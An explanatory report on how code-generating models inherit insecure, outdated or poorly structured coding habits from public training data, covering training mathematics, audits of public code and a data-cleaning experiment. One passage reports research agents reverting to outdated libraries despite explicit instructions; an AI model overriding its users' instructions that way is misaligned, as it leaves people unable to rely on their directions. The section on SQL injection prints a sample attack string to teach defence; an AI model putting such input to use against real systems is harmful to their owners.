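# How code-generating models inherit poor coding practices from public training data

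## What does it mean for a coding model to inherit poor practice?

A code-generating model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Given a request in ordinary language or a half-written file, it produces source code one token (a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket) at a time. Some of these models, such as GPT and Claude, are general-purpose, while others, such as StarCoder, specialise in programming. Most programmers use them through products such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor, or Claude Code, which works from the command line. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, rose from single digits to over 95 per cent. HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem,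 but does not measure whether the code is safe or whether another programmer could maintain it.

Code-generating models learn mostly from code that people have put on the public internet. Some of it is excellent, but some runs without errors and is still insecure, out of date or badly organised. A model inherits poor practice when it writes a faulty pattern because that pattern was in its training code. A resemblance between its output and the training code is not enough to establish this. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers and lists training data as one contributor to defective output, alongside the model's architecture, its later training, the wording of the request and the procedure for picking each token. A model can also write an unsafe query because the files it has just read are full of them.

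### Where the code comes from

The usual sources of training data are GitHub, where programmers store and share projects, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. Many model developers do not disclose their corpus, the body of code and text on which they train a model, so the clearest view comes from corpora that researchers have published. The best known is The Stack v2, which holds over three billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages, according to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025). Its makers drew on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that they kept files with a permissive licence or none at all and left out "copyleft" code, whose licences require derived works to carry the same terms. A file's licence has no bearing on its quality, so the makers needed separate steps to remove near-duplicates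 and filter the remaining files.

Other developers use popularity as a stand-in for quality. For the agent model ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025) selected about one million GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history) by how many users had bookmarked or copied them and how active their contributors were. It then cut an initial corpus of more than 200 billion tokens to 100 billion by removing duplicates, noise and inconsistent material. Popularity is decent evidence that a project is useful, but weaker evidence of the quality of any particular routine inside it, which may be ten years old and untouched since. Code that models write today can also end up in the training data of later models, a feedback loop that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists among the risks of AI-written code.

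### From pretraining to agents

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the corpus, and a small adjustment after each batch of predictions makes the actual next tokens more probable. Developers then post-train the model on chosen examples, people's preferences or rewards.

One example is Mellum 2, which the programming-tools company JetBrains released in May 2026. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining on about 10.6 trillion tokens in three phases, with the share of code rising from 23 to 42 to 59 per cent. The raw code came from public repositories, and the model trained on it three times, for roughly 958 billion tokens in all. The developers also added synthetic material, such as code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages.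 Post-training began with worked examples for the model to imitate. The model then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program automatically checks its attempts at mathematical and coding tasks and training makes successful ones more likely.

Public code also enters at this later stage. The developers of the MiniMax-M2 models crawl GitHub for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, usually with a description attached. They do this because, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a good pull request comes with tests, which give an objective signal of whether a solution is correct. The two-stage picture is a simplification, since some developers now add "midtraining" between the stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) offers an open recipe for midtraining.

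The way programmers use coding models has changed a good deal. The first Mellum only completed code. As a programmer typed, it suggested code to insert at the cursor, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Mellum 2 can also act as a coding agent, a model that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps.

The difference between code completion and agents matters because requests leave many choices open. Suppose somebody asks an agent to let customers search their past orders. The request does not mention how to build the database query, which library to use, what should happen when the database is down, or how to make sure that customers see only their own orders. A programmer using completion settles most of these questions while typing and sees each suggestion as it arrives, but a person using an agent may see only the finished change. Choices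 about design, security or risk that a person leaves to an agent are delegated judgement, and what a model writes when the request leaves a choice open is its default. If training code has shaped the default badly, it will do harm where the request did not ask for anything better.

### What counts as poor practice

Poor practice here means code that works but is insecure, outdated, fragile or hard to maintain. Such code survives because nothing visibly goes wrong, at least for a while, whereas programmers usually find out when a program gives wrong answers. He et al. print a short Python routine for registering users with several of these faults. It builds a database query unsafely and doesn't handle database failures. It also calls a function that a newer version of a popular data library no longer supports. The call worked when people wrote the training examples but stopped working when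 the library changed, so outdated code can become broken code.

A vulnerability is a narrower kind of problem, a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions, and most of them describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger.

Nearly all researchers who count such flaws classify them using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, created the list in 2006, and it has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. CWE-798, for example, covers passwords and keys written directly into the source code. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A password in a script is a weakness even if the script never leaves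 its author's laptop, and it becomes a vulnerability if the script is shipped to customers. Studies that match generated code against CWE entries therefore do not always show that anyone could attack the code.

The terms for poor structure are less precise. A code smell is a structural fault, such as duplication or dead code, that makes a program harder to change. *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) traces the term to the programmer Kent Beck and to *Refactoring*, the 1999 book by Martin Fowler to which Beck contributed. Smells are warning signs more than defects. *Code Smell*, a page on an early programmers' wiki, describes a smell as "only a symptom". Programmers disagree about which smells matter.

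Static analysers, tools that look for known faults in code without running it, do much of the counting. They can process huge amounts of code with little computing power. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a foundation that publishes security advice, says they are good at finding well-known flaws such as unsafe database queries. It also says that they raise many false alarms and have difficulty finding problems with authentication, access control and the misuse of cryptography. In the order search, for example, if the agent forgets to restrict results to the customer who is logged in, the code contains no suspicious pattern, because the business rule it breaks appears nowhere in the file. A count that relies on a static analyser can therefore include false alarms and also miss real faults.

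### A query that passes its tests

The standard example of a vulnerability that looks like perfectly good code is SQL injection, CWE-89 on the list. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. The example here adapts one from MITRE's *CWE-89*. A shop wants the order search described above, and a model writes this in Python:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer, item):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
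             + "' AND item = '" + item + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The name of the customer comes from the login, and the item is whatever the customer types into the search box. The function pastes both into a piece of text and sends the text to the database. If Alice searches for a lamp, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'alice' AND item = 'lamp'
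```

This returns Alice's lamp orders, which is correct. Now suppose that Alice types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after "lamp" closes the item's name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'alice' AND item = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition holds for any row that is one of Alice's lamp orders or for which "a" equals "a". Since "a" always equals "a", Alice gets every customer's orders. MITRE adds that on database servers that accept several statements at once, an attacker can use the same vulnerability to append a command that deletes the data.

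The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer, item):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (customer, item)).fetchall()
```

This is a parameterised query. The question marks are placeholders for the two values, which the program sends separately from the command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that this prevents injection because the programmer fixes all the SQL in advance, so the database can always distinguish code from data, whatever the user types. Alice's trick now makes the database search for an item whose name is literally `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, and it finds nothing.

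| What Alice types | Pasted query | Parameterised query |
|---|---|---|
| `lamp` | Alice's lamp orders | Alice's lamp orders |
| `child's chair` | An error | Alice's orders for that chair |
| `lamp' OR 'a'='a` | Every customer's orders | Nothing |

A functional test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. For this function, a programmer would probably put a few orders from Alice and Bob into a test database, search for Alice's lamp, and check that only Alice's lamp appears. Both versions would pass this and any similar test, because they behave identically on every input without a quotation mark, and few people think to include one. A test with an innocent apostrophe, as in the table's second row, would make the version with the pasted query crash, but it wouldn't reveal the security hole. A hurried programmer might then just strip out apostrophes,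 but MITRE points out that this fix would make a program record the surname O'Reilly incorrectly.

So a benchmark of functional tests cannot distinguish the two versions, and neither can a training reward based only on such tests. CSET says more generally that evaluations of coding models often measure whether code works but not whether it is secure, which may encourage developers to treat security as secondary.

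Programmers have known about SQL injection and how to prevent it for decades, but unsafe queries are still easy to find in public. Even Python's own manual includes one as a warning: *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example* (2022), a revision to that manual, shows a query with input pasted into it under the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" and then recommends placeholders.

### The argument in four claims

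People who worry about inherited faults often move quickly from the state of public code to a conclusion about how much freedom coding agents should have. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Public code contains much poor practice.
2. Models that learn from public code reproduce that practice in the code they write.
3. This makes the decisions that agents take unasked less trustworthy.
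4. People should therefore delegate less judgement to coding agents.

Each claim is meant to support the next, but each can be true or false independently of the others, and they require different kinds of evidence.

Public code could be full of queries built by pasting in user input, yet a model might hardly ever write one. Its developers might have filtered the corpus or trained the habit away afterwards, or the corpus might contain far more safe queries than unsafe ones. A model trained only on clean code might also write fragile code, because its later training rewarded only passing tests.

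Even if models do reproduce poor practice, an agent may run a static analyser, find the query with input pasted into it and replace it before anyone looks. Whether the agent is "less trustworthy" also depends on what it is compared with. Human programmers learned from many of the same tutorials and projects, and if they would have pasted the input just as often, leaving the choice to the agent makes the code no less secure. An agent can also deserve distrust for reasons unrelated to inheritance, for example if it writes impeccable queries but misunderstands which records its user wanted to delete.

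The claim about delegation is different because it concerns what people ought to do, which a failure rate alone can't settle. The answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could catch it, and how much work the agent saves. A hobbyist building a recipe site can reasonably leave nearly everything to an agent with mediocre habits. A hospital might have people make decisions about patient records even if the agent made fewer mistakes than its staff, because it wants a person to be accountable for those decisions.

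## How does training turn common code into a model's default?

Because of the way pretraining scores predictions, a model trained on public code should in theory reproduce the coding practices in it in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Later training can change those proportions, but a reward for passing functional tests does not favor the safer of two programs that both pass.

### Matching the corpus

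At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability close to zero gives a very large loss. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over the whole corpus, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

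Take the order search again, with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 functions in the corpus begin in exactly the same way, up to the point where the query needs the customer's name. In 700 of them the programmer pasted the name into the query (the weak method), and in 300 the programmer used a placeholder (the sound one). If the model gives the weak method probability q at this point, its average loss is

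```
L(q) = -0.7 ln(q) - 0.3 ln(1 - q)
```

The slope of this curve is -0.7/q + 0.3/(1 - q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. The loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.64 at q = 0.1. A model that chose the placeholder nine times out of ten (q = 0.1) would write better code, but its loss would be more than two and a half times that of a model that matched the corpus. The loss does not account for whether the code lets customers read each other's orders.

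The same reasoning applies to any number of possible next tokens. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each token equals the share of times that token follows the same context in the corpus. The weak method might have a 70 per cent share overall but a 5 per cent share in files that use placeholders everywhere else, and a model can learn both figures. It can also learn that careless code tends to be followed by more careless code, which is one reason models imitate faulty code in the prompt.

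Real models only approximate this. Nearly every context in a real task is new, so the model has to generalise from similar contexts, and which contexts it treats as similar cannot be determined from the loss. Developers also change the frequencies when they remove duplicates or repeat favoured sources. He and colleagues accept that learned distributions influence which patterns a model reproduces, but they found few studies that vary one property of the data while keeping the rest constant.

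### From a probability to a default

Once the model has computed its probabilities, a separate procedure picks the token. Its main setting is the temperature, T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model in the example pastes the name 70 per cent of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares them, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so the model pastes the name 0.49/0.58, or about 84 per cent, of the time. In *From Model to Breach* (2025), Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues tested open models for vulnerabilities at temperature 0.2, which would raise the figure in the example to 98.6 per cent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, raises it to 100 per cent.

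A low temperature can therefore turn a common habit into a nearly universal one. This applies to good practice too. If 70 per cent of the functions had used placeholders, greedy decoding would have removed the vulnerability from this context altogether. The effect depends on which method is more common at the point where the two diverge. In the order search, that point is the token after `customer =`, where a quotation mark leads to pasting and a question mark leads to a placeholder. That token almost entirely determines the rest of the line.

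If a model under greedy decoding writes faulty code in 30 per cent of completions, the faulty version was the likelier one in about 30 per cent of the contexts. This does not mean that 30 per cent of the training code had the fault.

### What a reward changes

Developers usually apply the same cross-entropy loss to the worked examples used early in post-training, so the model moves towards the proportions in those examples. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model's high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The aim is then to maximise

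```
average reward - β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of KL.

The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the model's outputs, has a simple form. Write p(y) for the new probability of an output y, p_ref(y) for the reference probability and R(y) for the reward. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

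```
R(y) - β [ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0
```

and rearranging gives

```
p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)
```

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this short proof. The result is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from the 2000s. For two competing outputs the constants cancel, which leaves

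```
new odds (weak : sound) = old odds × exp((R_weak - R_sound) / β)
```

If both versions of the order search pass the tests and earn the same reward, the exponent is zero and the odds stay at 70:30, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that weakening the penalty does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

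Reinforcement learning can increase the amount of weak code even if the odds of weak against sound code among working programs stay the same. Suppose that before training, 35 per cent of the model's attempts work but are insecure, 15 per cent work and are sound, and 50 per cent fail the tests. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of each working version against a failing one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After training, 70 per cent of attempts are insecure, 30 per cent are sound, and fewer than one in 20,000 fails. The pass rate on functional tests has risen from 50 to nearly 100 per cent, and the share of working but insecure programs has doubled. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limiting case the "filtered model", which is the original model with the failures removed and the relative probabilities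 of everything else unchanged.

Now let a security check subtract d from the reward of the weak version. The odds of the weak version are multiplied by exp(-d/β). With β still at 0.1:

| Penalty d | Weak share of working programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |

A penalty of about 0.085 is enough to make the sound version the more likely one, and greedy decoding would then always choose it. In theory, then, training with security rewards is a powerful remedy, but only for faults that the check detects, because d is zero for those it misses.

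Small differences in reward can just as easily favour the weak version. If using placeholders made the model fail functional tests slightly more often, lowering its average reward by 0.03, and β were 0.01, the weak version's odds would shift from 70:30 to about 98:2.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that the tests do not measure security at all, which is realistic for many coding tasks, and that training reaches the exact optimum, which is not. Dymetman shows what can go wrong, using a model small enough to calculate exactly. It produces sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. Each token can depend only on the one before it, so the model cannot represent the link between first and last. With a fairly weak penalty (β = 0.2), training put 97 per cent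 of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1 or less, nearly all of it went to one sequence. The filtered model would have given about 49 per cent to six passing sequences that had almost no probability after training.

A large language model is much more flexible than this, but it may also be unable to match the filtered model exactly. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, and a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

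The invented example suggests that the weak version would come to dominate. The simplest learner has one adjustable score for each kind of output and no KL penalty. The standard update to each score is the output's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. With 35 per cent of attempts weak, 15 per cent sound and 50 per cent failing, the average reward is 0.5. The weak version's update is 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, and the sound version's is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The weak version gains more only because the model already writes it more often. If training follows this rule until 99 per cent of attempts pass, the weak version makes up about 92 per cent of all attempts. Practical algorithms rescale their updates and use random samples, so the exact figure means little, but the calculation shows how a majority among passing attempts can grow even when the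 rewards are equal.

Once every attempt at a task passes, the rewards no longer differ and so stop pushing the model to change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with later methods, describes a technique that discards tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail, because they provide no learning signal. This technique would discard a task that the model reliably passes with insecure code. The survey also describes ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. With equal rewards, this would leave the ideal odds at 70:30, but with a security penalty, each round that reached its optimum would multiply the odds by exp(-d/β) again.

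Measurements confirm that post-training can move a default a long way, though not always in the right direction. Vallez and colleagues gave open models 17 unfinished Python programs, each designed to invite a particular type of flaw, and generated 25 completions for each. They then used CodeQL, a static analyser, to find what share of the syntactically valid completions was vulnerable:

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
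|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 27.5% | 37.4% |

The table shows that instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, can change habits learned in pretraining. Vulnerable completions fell by well over half in three of the six models but rose in the largest. The table doesn't test the reward formula, because developers combine different methods and data in instruction training. These models are also now old.

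### Why old code has an advantage

When a library introduces a better way of doing something, there are years of published examples of the old way and almost none of the new one. Programmers then leave much of the old code unchanged. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that only 22 per cent of outdated library calls were ever upgraded. The security company Veracode also points to legacy code to explain why models do badly in Java.

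Wang, Huang and colleagues ran the main study of deprecated calls, which a library's makers advise against and usually plan to remove. They collected 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries and searched public repositories for functions that used them. They found 9,022 functions with a deprecated call and 19,103 with a replacement. Deprecated calls were in the majority in only one library, Transformers, by 100 to 63. New calls can evidently overtake old ones in time, but a model's training data stops at some earlier date, when the balance may have been less favourable.

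The researchers cut off each function just before the call and asked seven models, including GPT-3.5, to write the next line. Most completions used neither the deprecated call nor its replacement. Among those that used either, between 25 and 38 per cent used the deprecated one, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 37.4 per cent.

The models wrote the old call in 70 to 90 per cent of relevant completions when the opening came from a function that had used it, but in only 9 to 18 per cent when the opening came from a function that had used the new call. The researchers also measured the probabilities directly in the six open models and found that the deprecated call was significantly more probable in the first kind of opening and the replacement in the second. Models that match conditional frequencies would be expected to behave this way, since old-fashioned code tends to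 surround old-fashioned calls. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of openings that the researchers happened to find. The 9 to 18 per cent figure is more informative, because in those cases the models wrote an outdated call where a human programmer had written the current one.

A simple count of old and new calls doesn't easily explain how often models use deprecated functions from PyTorch, a machine learning library. PyTorch's developers moved many functions to a new module without changing how they worked, so `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq` and the surrounding code could stay the same. The search found 6,406 new calls and 4,726 old ones, yet the models used the deprecated version in roughly 50 to 70 per cent of relevant completions. If the context gave no clue about which version to use, matching the search's proportions would have produced the deprecated one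 about 42 per cent of the time. Older training data may account for the difference, but the researchers could not check this for models whose training data is secret.

More recent models still do worse on library calls that change between versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries, without letting them look anything up. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026, scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed calls than on stable ones. The gap was widest for the newest versions. In a separate test on PyTorch, it still widened when three models were allowed to reason at length.

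The models rarely chose a function that existed only in another version of the library. Their outdated knowledge showed more clearly in the details of how they called functions. When they chose the wrong function, it was usually either invented or a real one that did not fit the task. The real ones tended to be common functions that work in most versions, and these errors are harder to notice than invented names. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent consults the documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar function that still runs does not reveal one.

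Models also tend to choose older releases of libraries. For *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to label each library with a version number. Each model's median choice was between 9 and 31 months older than its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. For `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75 per cent of the labels were for a single release out of more than 50. Qwen3.5-397B had both the latest cutoff, January 2026, and the longest lag, with a median choice from June 2023.

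Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to older releases having had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and project files. Their explanation fits the results, although they could not inspect the training data. The request also required the models to name a version. When the researchers asked for a separate list of required libraries instead, most models left out most of the version numbers, which usually leads the installer to fetch the latest release.

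An instruction to use current software does not always override a model's default. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own, reports that agents went back to outdated libraries despite explicit instructions about versions. After an error, the model running the experiments often attributed the problem to the imported libraries and restored the versions it had seen in training.

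### Why a model can know a rule and not apply it

The corpus also contains security guides, and models can recite their advice, but pretraining does not require them to apply it in place of the habits they pick up from ordinary code. The loss measures each prediction in its own context and has no term for consistency between contexts. After a question about preventing SQL injection, the likely continuation is advice to use placeholders, but after the opening lines of an ordinary function, it is whatever programmers usually write there. A model that predicts both accurately can end up recommending one method and using another.

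Even a guide's warnings can have a limited effect on the code a model writes. The Python manual's unsafe query comes directly after a comment telling readers never to write one. A model can learn from this that unsafe queries follow such warnings, but most unsafe queries in public code have no warning beside them. Models do generalise from explanations to code to some extent, so this mechanism should produce only a partial gap between what they know about safe code and what they write.

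Several studies have found that models can often recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote themselves. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 pieces of their own code that a formal solver had proved vulnerable. They identified 70 of them (78.7 per cent) as vulnerable. Because every piece was vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, and asking a model to look for vulnerabilities is itself a strong hint. The result still shows that the models could often identify vulnerabilities they had not avoided. In 69.9 per cent of reviews in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents likewise identified flaws they had introduced.

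*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this the "knowledge–actuation gap". It compares models' scores on questions about secure coding with the share of their programs that are both functional and secure, and finds the second much lower. The two scores come from different kinds of test, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. To write a secure program, a model has to remember the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and implement it without breaking anything else.

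Sometimes a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Cipollone and colleagues found that stating the required library version changed the models' answers but did not improve them, which suggests that the models had never reliably learned which details belonged to which version. A reminder can help a model that would recognise the flaw on review, but a model that has mixed up two versions of a library needs the documentation.

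The library releases in the study by Wang, Wu and colleagues could involve either problem. Between 72 and 91 per cent of the known vulnerabilities in the releases were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the warnings could have been in the training data. That doesn't show that a model learned them, and a warning that names a release once may have less influence than the thousands of project files that list the same release as a requirement.

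## Is poor training code the cause of poor generated code?

If models match their training code, removing a fault from that code should make it rarer in the output. Researchers have tested this mostly by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on chosen examples. Small models trained on cleaned code wrote far fewer faults than models trained on the same code uncleaned, so poor training code does cause poor generated code in those settings. It is not the only cause, because some faults remained almost as common after researchers removed every example their tools could find.

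### How much training code is faulty?

Estimates for public Python code run from 5 per cent of functions to 97 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things as faults.

In the largest of these audits, *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues checked 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They used Semgrep, a static analyser that compares code with a library of known patterns. Using 686 rules, Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98 per cent. More than half of the problems were lapses in good practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding or requesting a web page without a time limit. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or 1 per cent of the whole collection, had a security problem. The most common was unsafe loading of stored data from an untrusted source, and SQL injection was also among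 the top five.

*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) used Bandit, an analyser that looks only for security problems, to check 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their descriptions from GitHub. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, or about 6 per cent. This is six times Semgrep's rate for security problems, which made up only part of its 4.98 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Bandit treats a web request without a time limit as a security problem and Semgrep does not. Xia and Alalfi also accept that some of Bandit's warnings were false alarms, but they had too many functions to check by hand.

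The highest figures come from an earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues, who found faults in 39 to 97 per cent of functions, depending on the dataset. They used PyLint, which also checks formatting, and its most frequent warnings were for bad indentation and overlong lines. Improta and colleagues ran all their functions through an automatic formatter first, so their count could not include these faults.

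Naming rules can inflate a total in the same way. *Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched about 450,000 CodeSearchNet functions for code smells with the analyser SonarQube. SonarQube reported 203,180 smells, but two thirds were names that broke a convention.

*Cracks in The Stack* uses each file's history instead of an analyser. The researchers looked for files later changed in an update whose description cited a CVE number, the identifier of a publicly catalogued vulnerability. In the most heavily filtered edition of The Stack v2, they found 19,944 such files, about one in 4,400. The updates cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities. This method misses fixes whose descriptions do not cite a CVE number, and it can count harmless files because an update that repairs one file often changes others. The researchers found newer versions of about 10 per cent of all files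 in this edition, and half of the updates they traced dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the corpus came out.

A model's default depends most on how often a fault appears in code where it could occur, and none of these percentages measures that. In the order search, the relevant figure is the share of unsafe queries among functions that build a query from user input. That share could be high even if only 1 per cent of all functions have a security fault, because the total includes functions that never touch a database and so cannot contain SQL injection.

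### Why similar faults do not prove the cause

Many researchers find faults in generated code, note that public code has the same faults, and conclude that training on public code caused them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* states as fact that insecure output comes from pretraining data. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that every model in the study produced vulnerable code, but says only that this "suggests" models reproduce insecure patterns from their training data.

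*How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) tested CodeLlama 7B and Mistral 7B and found both prone to 10 of 13 types of code smell. The researchers believe that public training code is responsible, but they leave a detailed investigation of causes to others. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) provides a little more evidence by reporting a strong correlation between the smells in models' code and those in human-written code. The researchers take this as a sign that the training data caused the smells.

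The correlation may also exist because some tasks tend to result in messy code. A function that has to handle a dozen special cases will probably be long and deeply nested whether a person or a model writes it. The same code smells would then appear on the same tasks even if the model had never seen a badly written example.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the training code and keep everything else the same. They cannot do this with commercial models, whose developers keep the training data secret, so they work with open models.

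### Removing the faulty functions

Improta and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind. They started with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model already pretrained on two trillion tokens. They fine-tuned one copy on all 4.4 million functions from their audit, and another on the 4.16 million that remained after they removed every function with a Semgrep warning or a syntax error. They then gave both copies and the original model the same 551,641 descriptions of Python functions to implement, and checked the results with Semgrep.

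| | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality fault | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The copy trained on clean functions wrote 63 per cent fewer faulty functions than the copy trained on everything. It solved about as many HumanEval problems, and the one-point difference was not statistically significant. The clean training set was 6 per cent smaller, but that reduction seems too small to explain the effect by itself, so the likely cause is the kind of code the researchers removed.

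One test description asked for a function to hash a vehicle listing's identification number, which means converting it into a scrambled code of fixed length. The copy of the model trained on everything used MD5, an old method with known weaknesses, while the copy trained on clean functions used the stronger SHA-256. Both functions did what the description asked, but the default hashing method changed with the training data.

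The results also fit the idea that models roughly match the frequency of faults in their training code. Faults affected 4.98 per cent of the full training set and 5.85 per cent of the functions that the first copy wrote. The original model's rate was 7.09 per cent, so fine-tuning on ordinary public code lowered the rate even though that code contained faults. Improta and colleagues could not determine why the original model did worse, because they had no access to its pretraining data.

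### Which faults became rarer

The overall improvement hides large differences between types of fault. Improta and colleagues published the total number of issues for each model and the percentage that belonged to each type. Multiplying the two gives approximate counts:

| Type of issue | No fine-tuning | All functions | Clean functions | Change from all to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
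| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Total issues fell by about 69 per cent, but security issues fell by only about 45 per cent. Security issues were a small part of the total, so the overall drop mostly reflects fewer lapses in good practice and fewer maintainability problems. The lower figure is the relevant one for estimating how much cleaner data would reduce vulnerabilities.

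The experiment does not show why security improved less. The model may have learned insecure patterns in pretraining that a single pass through clean examples only partly replaced. The original model produced about as many security issues as the copy trained on all functions, which is consistent with this explanation because that copy may have kept patterns it already had.

Syntax errors are the clearest sign that models also make mistakes they didn't learn from their training data. Only 0.84 per cent of the training functions had one, compared with 7.13 per cent of the functions that the first copy wrote. Removing every faulty training example that Semgrep could find lowered the rate only to 6.68 per cent. A model can leave a bracket unclosed without having been trained on code with that error, just as an agent can omit an access rule halfway through building an application.

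Some maintainability faults also seem to come from the model rather than its training code. The first copy often left out the parentheses needed to call a method, or wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues report that both faults were rare in the training code. Maintainability faults made up about 65 per cent of the issues in the copy's output, but appeared in only about 20 per cent of the flagged training functions.

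Yet maintainability issues fell by 71 per cent after the cleaning. If they had been purely the model's own errors, removing a few flagged examples should have made little difference. The examples may have taught the model a pattern that it then used far more often than human programmers had, so even a fault that is rare in the corpus can come partly from it. The 13,800 maintainability issues that remained must have other origins, because the clean training set contained no flagged functions. They could come from pretraining, from faulty examples that Semgrep missed, or from the model's own mistakes.

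### How far the result can be generalised

Improta and colleagues tested one model, one programming language and one data source, and they say their findings hold only for that setting. The model was also tiny by current standards. A larger model might be better at distinguishing careful code from careless code and at keeping to the careful kind, but it might also learn rare faults more thoroughly.

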